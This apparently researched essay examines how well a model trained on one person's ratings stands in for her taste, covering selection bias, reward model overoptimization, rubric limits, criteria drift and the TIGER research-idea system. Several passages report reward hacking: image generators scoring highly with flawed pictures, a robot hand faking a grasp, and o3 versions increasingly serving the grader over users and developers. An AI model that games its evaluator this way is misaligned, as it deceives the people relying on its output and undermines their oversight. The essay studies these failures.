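A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. They compare this with 74.1% for a single designer, but their formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. In a 3–2 split, for example, three of the five designers count as agreeing with the majority. Compared only with the other four, each of those three faces a 2–2 tie, and each of the remaining two is outvoted 3–1. Because 46.6% of the pairs split 3–2, leaving out each designer's own vote lowers the 74.1% to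 only about 60%, if a tie counts as half.

By that measure, the small model was roughly as good as one designer at predicting what the rest would choose, although the comparison is loose because the model's score measures agreement with all five designers. The existing systems did much worse, partly because many tended to favour an image for its position on the screen. When Zhu and colleagues counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the two images were swapped, the language models among these systems agreed with the designers on 55% to 66% of the pairs.

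## Whether a copied taste holds when a machine acts on it

A model that predicts a painter's choices fairly well could do three jobs for her. It could filter existing work and leave the doubtful cases to her, as Lomas's network did. It could also pick a single winner from thousands of candidates, or supply the scores that a generator is trained to raise.

Filtering is the easiest use of a copied taste, because the candidates resemble those she rated and she still looks at most of what gets through. Picking is harder, because only the highest score counts. Training a generator is harder still, because the generator changes in response to the scores and can end up making kinds of pictures that she never rated and that the evaluator has no basis for judging.

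### Why the top score is too high

Suppose a painter would give a program's prints 5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator gives each print her score plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator is right on average, and its scores correlate with hers at about 0.7. But if it scores a thousand prints, the top one probably scored highest partly because it was good and partly because a large error raised its score.

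Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case:

expected true score = average + (evaluator's score − average) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. Both are 1 here, so error accounts for half of the amount by which the evaluator's score exceeds the average.

| Prints to choose from | Evaluator's score for its top choice | Painter's own score for that print |
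|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 |

The painter still gains from a longer search, but the evaluator's score rises twice as fast as hers. Someone who saw only the evaluator's score would think the program was nearly perfect. A better evaluator narrows the difference. If its errors were half as large, the highest-scoring print among a thousand would get 8.6 from the evaluator and 7.9 from her.

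With random errors of this kind, a longer search never makes the result worse on average. Real evaluators also make errors that are not random, and with those a longer search can make the result worse.

### Rising scores and falling quality

In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when a language model is increasingly optimized to score well with a learned evaluator, called a reward model. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these. They then used a small reward model's scores to improve a language model's answers, either by picking the best of many or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

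At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score levelled off and fell while the small model's kept rising. When the method was to pick the best of *n* answers, the true gain followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and its square is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the evaluator's errors offset that rise. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers raises quality by 0.90, and choosing the best of 100 raises it by 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 at 60,000. The researchers chose the form of the curve from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of a search of 60,000.

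Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small model had learned from. If longer answers are always better in the training examples, a reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it past the point where it helps. Similarly, a network that had learned from Lomas's ratings to score intricate forms highly might give its highest scores to forms so dense that he would file them under "mess".

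Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Today's models start with much more general knowledge, so a painter may need fewer comparisons. The experiment didn't include mistakes by the people who give the feedback. In an earlier OpenAI project, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

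More comparisons bring diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model as the judge, and found the best gain that each could support. That gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. A painter who went from 200 comparisons to 400 would raise it by about 6%, if the rule holds for so few.

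The curve fitted the results closely, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The theory behind the curve also assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of any other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. But a painter trains an evaluator because her verdict on one print helps predict her verdict on the next. The slow growth is therefore a better guide for her than the exact percentages. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that a developer with few comparisons should let the generator move only a short way from where it started.

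### Image generators that learn to score well

Developers of image generators have met the same problem. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse, and notes that stopping the training early limits the damage without removing the cause. In *GARDO* (2025), the generator learned to score well with a program that reads text in pictures, but the pictures got worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across a wide range of scoring methods, generators consistently learned to score highly with unrealistic pictures full of visual flaws.

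The pictures may also become more alike. According to *PAST* (2026), giving too much weight to a single signal, such as visual appeal, can lead to distorted structure, lost detail or uniform patterns. There is less evidence for lost variety than for lost quality, because most researchers have mentioned lost variety only in passing. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* cites DRaFT, a training method whose models sometimes lost variety and developed visual patterns specific to the score they were trained to raise.

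Variety can disappear even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. A common form of training rewards high scores but penalises the generator for departing from its original behaviour. If it fully succeeds, this training multiplies the original frequency of each kind of picture by exp(*b* × score), where *b* is how strongly the training favours the score. Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of hard-edged and soft-edged pictures, and a painter gives them 1.0 and 0.8. With *b* at 5, about 73% of the new pictures have hard edges, and with *b* at 20, about 98% do, even though she likes soft edges nearly as much.

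These generators don't need to represent a grader, because training reinforces whatever scores well. More capable models, however, may learn to work for the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. An AI agent with this habit might give a painter what her evaluator rewards even when it had good reason to think she would dislike the result. A more accurate evaluator would make such conflicts rarer but would not remove the habit.

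### What written criteria leave out

The evaluator can also be a rubric. Spangher and colleagues first compared how well their criteria and their full model pick winners among real texts, as judged by readers' votes. In 523 groups of stories, each group written to a single prompt, a random pick was popular 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the criteria's top choice and 73% for the full model's. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks, although some tasks had only eight or ten groups.

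They then had both evaluators choose from sets that mixed machine-written stories, jokes and mathematical answers with texts by people. No person had judged the machine-written texts, so the researchers checked where each evaluator ranked the other's top choice. In the main text of the paper, the full model's top choice came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top choice reached only the 60th percentile of the full model's. They conclude that selecting by stated criteria loses more of the unstated preferences than selecting by the full model loses of the stated ones. They attribute this to the full model having learned most of what the criteria measure, while the criteria don't measure the preferences they leave out.

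In one set of 22 stories about a necromancer, the story ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. It got full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue, which got full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each story came around tenth in the other ranking. If a generator were trained on those criteria, a writer who cared about voice would lose most of what she wanted.

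The paper's appendix gives a much smaller difference than the ten points in the main text. Over 852 sets, excluding candidates from a close relative of the full model, the two percentiles are 71 and 69. The 2.3-point difference is probably not due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 4.2). It appears for stories and jokes but not for mathematical answers. Spangher and colleagues add that it may come partly from the coarse four-level scale used to score texts on the criteria.

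Another result from the same test favours the criteria. In the larger group of story sets, people had written a quarter of the candidates. The criteria picked a story by a person in 74% of the sets, and the full model did so in 55%. If the human stories were generally better, the criteria led to better choices. The researchers did not train a generator on either evaluator, so the claim that training on rubrics removes unstated taste is still a prediction. I find it plausible, because training for a score gives a generator no reason to keep qualities the score leaves out, but the measured effect is small.

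### When the person changes

An evaluator records a person's preferences at the time they rated, and rating can change those preferences. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners set up automatic checks on a language model's output. The practitioners worked out the criteria they needed for grading while they graded. As they saw more outputs, they added criteria for faults they had not expected and reinterpreted some of their earlier ones.

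Nine people is a small sample, but Cohen's changing reasons for choosing among AARON's images fit the same pattern. A painter's standard may therefore change between her first hundred ratings and her last hundred. If it does, a model that treats all the ratings alike will learn a mixture of her earlier and later standards, which doesn't match her taste at any point.

If her ratings change, whether the copy should be updated to match depends on why they changed. Suppose she notices after fifty prints that the program always puts the figure in the middle, and she starts to mark this down. She has found a fault that her early ratings missed, so the copy should be updated and the early ratings should count for less. If she marks everything down because she is tired, the copy should stay as it is. The decision is harder when the copy itself caused the change. If she sees only prints that the copy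 has selected, much as Botto's voters see only what an evaluator has selected, she might after a year come to like the kind it selects. Updating the copy to match her new ratings would then train it on preferences it had helped to create.

Copied tastes seem to go out of date at very different speeds. Spangher and colleagues retrained their full model on older texts alone and tested it on later ones. These are group tastes, so they are only a rough guide to one person's.

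| What the model predicted | Trained on texts up to | Loss of AUC on later texts |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases that journalists picked up | 2021 | 0.066 |
| Upvotes for jokes | 2018 | 0.042 |
| Acceptance of research papers | 2024 | 0.011 |
| Papers highlighted at conferences | 2024 | 0.009 |
| Most-read BBC articles | 2022 | 0.007 |

Only the first two losses are clearly larger than chance. For jokes, the loss cut the full model's advantage over written criteria from 0.060 to 0.007. The criteria lost little performance with age, but the comparison favors them because the researchers had searched for criteria in texts from every year and refitted only the weights on the older ones. The older press-release model also had about a fifth fewer training examples. Still, a painter who has some stated criteria might keep them as a check on an aging learned model.

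Fresh ratings also help while a generator is training, because they cover the new kinds of pictures it has begun to make. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer splits a fixed amount of training into *k* rounds and collects new feedback for each, the extra gain grows with the logarithm of *k*. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from four to eight. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that the evaluator fails at the same rate in every round.

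These results don't establish a fixed schedule, but every few months a painter could judge some pairs of prints she has judged before, mixed with new pairs drawn at random from the generator. If her answers on the old pairs have changed more than they usually do from one week to the next, her taste has probably changed. If those answers are stable but the evaluator does badly on the new pairs, the generator is probably making prints unlike those the evaluator learned from. She should supply new ratings in either case, but her old ones remain useful unless her taste has changed.

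A hundred pairs can be too few for this check. If the evaluator matched her judgment on 80 of 100 pairs last time and 70 of 100 now, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

### One researcher's taste in ideas

A recent system copies individual people's judgment and then trains a generator on the copy. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, chose research ideas as their subject, since researchers often have to decide which project is worth months of work before anyone knows how it will turn out. The method has four steps:

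1. Five language models propose 2,000 ideas in response to 400 real research requests, five ideas for each.
2. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rate all 2,000. The two people use a scale from −2 to 2.
3. For each rater, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings and the order of the ideas within each request. It then stays fixed.
4. A smaller language model writes eight ideas for each request. Training makes it more likely to write ideas like those that scored above the average of their group.

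The system has several safeguards against undeserved high scores. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language so that confident wording doesn't raise its score. A separate quality judge marks the idea from 0 to 4 on each of faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and each mark lost lowers the reward by a quarter of a point. Excessive length and a wrong format can each lower it by up to two points. For example, an idea with a taste score of 1.5 and marks of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4 loses one point, so its final reward is 0.5.

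Much of the system's performance depended on these safeguards. Gu and colleagues removed them one at a time from the generator trained on ratings from GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models, and had Terra compare the results with the complete system's. All the figures come from 76 requests.

| Alternative to the complete system | Times Terra chose the alternative | Times Terra chose the complete system |
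|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 31 | 45 |
| No taste score | 25 | 51 |
| No quality judge | 7 | 69 |
| Original model with no training | 16 | 60 |
| Original model, best of eight ideas by taste score | 16 | 60 |

Without the quality judge, the generator was trained mainly to score well on a copy of Terra's taste, and Terra rejected its ideas nine times out of ten. The original model, with no training, did better against the same opponent. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that training on the copied taste without quality checks made the ideas worse by Terra's own standard. Picking the best of eight ideas by the taste score also brought no visible benefit. The taste score did help when combined with the quality judge: the complete system beat the version without the taste score by two to one.

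The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which system had written which. One preferred their generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a combined total of 36 or more out of 60 about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by then. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which the study had used to propose some of the original ideas, would have been a harder comparison.

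It is also unclear how personal the copies were. On the first researcher's pairs, that researcher's own reward model ordered 76.6% correctly and the second researcher's model ordered 74.7% correctly. On the second researcher's pairs, that researcher's own model got 80.0% right and the first researcher's model got 74.6%. The researchers had also used these pairs to decide when to stop training each model, which gives each researcher's own model a small advantage. Most of what the two models learned therefore seems to be taste that the researchers share.

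To test for personal taste more directly, Gu and colleagues had each of the three language models compare ideas from its own generator with ideas from the other two. Each model chose its own generator's ideas more often, by margins from 19–11 to 29–1. Gu and colleagues did not report this test for the two people. Both people's results could have come from a generator that had learned only to write ideas most researchers like.

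The same people and models whose ratings had trained the system thus also judged its success. This is the right choice for taste, but the raters had already scored ideas for all 400 requests, including the 76 that Gu and colleagues kept for testing, so the trial covered new ideas on subjects the raters already knew. The judges also compared ideas one pair at a time, which can't show whether a generator has begun to propose the same sort of project repeatedly.

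Unlike prints, research ideas can be tested externally by carrying out the study, but nobody has yet done so for these ideas. Gu and colleagues also leave changing preferences to future work, although a researcher who spends six months on a recommended idea and finds nothing will probably rate the next one differently.
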